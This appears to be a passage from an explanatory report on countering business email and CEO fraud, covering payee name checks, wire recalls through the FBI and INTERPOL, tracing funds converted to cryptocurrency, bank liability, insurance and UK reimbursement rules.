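Banks in several countries now compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before a customer confirms a payment. In the EU, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the names match, and the payee's bank answers "match", "close match" or "no match", or says that it can't check, as Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains. The United States has a more limited service.

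| Place | Introduced | Source of the name | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2019–20 | The payee's bank | More than 99% of Faster Payments, the main system for everyday transfers |
| Eurozone | October 2025 | The payee's bank | Euro transfers, but companies can opt out for batches |
| Australia | July 2025 | The payee's bank | More than 100 financial institutions |
| United States | 2026 | Records of past payments | Optional for banks |

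The British coverage figure comes from the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. British customers were making more than 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025, according to *Pay.UK publishes 2025 annual report*, an announcement from the company that runs the UK's main payment systems.

Many European companies don't use the check for batches of payments. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) reports that companies opted out for 80% of the ordinary euro payment files it covered in January 2026, and 67% of the instant ones. The bank says that most company payment software doesn't yet include the extra step, and that someone has to investigate each mismatch. Harmless differences, such as "Ltd." instead of "Limited", can cause a mismatch. Worldline, a payments company that sells the service, reports 52% full matches,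 38% close matches and 10% mismatches in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone*. If most of those mismatches are harmless, false alarms could be a problem here, as they are with detection software.

The best figures on how customers respond come from Australia. In Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026), one institution reports that customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a mismatch. More than 10,000 of these, or about 2%, were going to accounts on a financial crime list. The others may have included payments with mistyped details, duplicate attempts and payments to fraudulent accounts not yet listed. Westpac (2026), a large Australian bank, added the check to its online system for corporate customers on 30 March.

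Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Payee Name Verification* describes the US service, which initially checks a payee's name against 12 months of past payments instead of asking the payee's bank. RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, notes that an account receiving its first payment has no history to search. CEO fraud often involves a new account, so the service may be least useful in those cases. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, has asked the Federal Reserve to support a Confirmation of Payee system.

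Even the British version has a basic weakness against CEO fraud. It can reveal that an account supposedly belonging to a law firm is in another name. But if the supposed lawyer asks for payment to a holding company the thieves control, and gives the company's real name, the names will match. International wires also usually fall outside these systems, so a transfer from Florida to Slovakia would probably not be checked this way.

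RedCompass Labs credits name checks and payment warnings with reducing British losses from redirected payments to a record low. UK Finance, whose report it cites, says only that these measures "may help". Losses to CEO fraud fell by half in 2025, but name checks had already been in use for years, so something else may have caused the drop.

### Why the first hours matter

A wire transfer is hard to undo because the receiving bank may let the customer use the money at once. Payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, are "immediate, final, and irrevocable", according to Forvis Mazars' *Federal Reserve Banks Payment System Updates* (2025). A recall is therefore a request for another bank's help, and it works only if money is still in the account.

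The victim should first ring its bank and request a recall. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) also tells victims to ask for any necessary indemnification documents, in which one party promises to cover another's losses if the recall proves mistaken. A receiving bank may want that protection before taking money from its own customer. The victim should then report the full transaction details to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre.

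IC3's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, uses a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. If a case meets the criteria, the team sends the details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze, as the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains. If the money has already moved to a second account, the team can send the same request to the bank that holds it. For transfers abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FBI staff in embassies and foreign police. Past FBI guidance required international requests to be made within 72 hours of the transfer.

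In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents, in which thieves tried to take $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million:

$679 million ÷ $1,164 million = 58%

The rate was 56% for hospitals, banks and other organisations in sectors the US government calls critical infrastructure. Most of the known victims in the New York case are in those sectors.

A typical victim should expect worse odds than 58%. The team's cases involved less than 6% of the $20.9 billion in losses that IC3 recorded that year, and the other victims may have reported too late or paid in ways the team couldn't trace. Freezing the money also doesn't guarantee that a victim will get it back, since several victims may claim the same account.

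The Recovery Asset Team's direct contacts can still help. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. Their bank knew about the fraud, and the real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success. When the team asked, the receiving bank confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

One victim's report can also protect another. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer reported sending $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the team had it frozen. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled the money.

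### Stopping payments across borders

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, launched a system called Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP) in 2022, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*. Police in one country use it to ask police in another to block a transfer, in ordinary currency or cryptocurrency. INTERPOL doesn't move or freeze the money itself, so the result depends on how quickly police and banks in the second country act and what its laws allow.

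The best-known success began on 15 July 2024, when a commodity company in Singapore received an email that appeared to come from a supplier and gave a new bank account in Timor-Leste. The company sent the money and went to the police on 23 July. INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024) puts the payment at $42.3 million, of which about 95% was recovered. The company went to the police eight days after the email, so a late report can still succeed if the thieves have left the money in the account.

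Security Affairs' *INTERPOL Operation First Light Nets 5,811 Arrests and Seizes $293 Million* reports that Singapore and Oman more recently used I-GRIP to block a $6.6 million transfer from a business email compromise. The $293 million is the total intercepted in a wider police operation against fraud in 2026. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* describes I-GRIP as one of several methods the police used. INTERPOL does not appear to publish a success rate for I-GRIP, and announcements of large recoveries leave out the requests that failed.

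British victims of CEO fraud got back only 20% of their losses in 2025, according to UK Finance, compared with 48% for false invoices and 61% for all scams in which the victim authorised the payment. The British figures include cases where recovery failed, while the FBI's 58% covers only incidents its team took on, which probably explains much of the difference between 20% and 58%. For the hypothetical $2.7 million payment, a 58% recovery would be about $1.57 million and a 20% recovery $540,000.

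### What changes after conversion to cryptocurrency

Once the stolen money has been converted into cryptocurrency, investigators have to find a company that can block it, such as an exchange where the thieves hold an account. The issuers of some digital currencies tied to the dollar can freeze them directly. Nobody can freeze bitcoin held in a wallet the thieves control themselves.

Thieves can also swap one cryptocurrency for another on a different network, so investigators have to match records from both networks. Police in Thailand found in 2026 that suspects had used such swaps, and Security Affairs reported that a 20-year-old suspect's wallet had processed more than $122.5 million in ten months.

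The Fideuram case suggests that stolen money is less likely to be recovered once it is converted into cryptocurrency. The money sent to Hong Kong was recovered, while the missing money ended up in cryptocurrency. But the Hong Kong transfer was also the last, so a faster response may explain its recovery as much as the lack of conversion.

### Why the company usually bears the loss

In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, governs most wire transfers between businesses. A bank generally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise, such as one sent by a hacker, unless the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. In CEO fraud, an employee with authority to make payments gives the order. The payment is normally still authorised even though the employee was mistaken about the reason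 for it, so the company bears the loss.

Suing the receiving bank is difficult too. Article 4A lets that bank rely on the account number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a federal appeals court overturned a judgment of about $559,000 against a credit union that had put a company's payments into a stranger's account. The credit union's software had flagged the mismatched names, but no one had read the warnings, and the court held that the credit union was liable only if it actually knew about the mismatch. A US bank that doesn't check for mismatches may therefore face less legal risk than one that finds them and does nothing.

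Insurance may cover part of the loss. Medidata's insurer refused to pay, arguing that the company's computer fraud policy covered hacking, not a transfer its own staff had approved. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for Medidata because the fraudsters had manipulated its email system to display the president's name. That reasoning might not help a company deceived by a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, and other courts have read similar policies more narrowly.

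Many insurers now sell separate cover for "social engineering", meaning fraud by deception. The limit is often much lower than for other crimes, and some policies pay only if the employee made a callback first. With a limit of $250,000, and before any deductible, the invented manufacturer would still lose:

$2.7 million − $1.57 million frozen and returned − $250,000 = $880,000

If it recovered only 20% of the payment, it would lose $1.91 million.

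### Why reimbursement rules leave out large companies

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into authorising a payment. They paid back £112 million in the first nine months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The rules cover individuals, charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. UK Finance lists further limits, including a maximum of £85,000 and a requirement that the money go between UK accounts. A large company sending $2.7 million abroad would not qualify. Even if it did, £85,000 would cover only about 4% of the payment.

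The usual argument for excluding large companies from reimbursement is that they can afford staff, controls and insurance, and might take less care if a bank guaranteed their payments. A single corporate loss could also threaten a small bank. The argument for including them is that receiving banks would have a financial reason to find and close thieves' accounts. British rules normally create that incentive by splitting the cost of reimbursement equally between the sending and receiving firms. When the victim is a large company, the receiving bank doesn't face that cost, although it may be the only business in the chain that has met the account holder.
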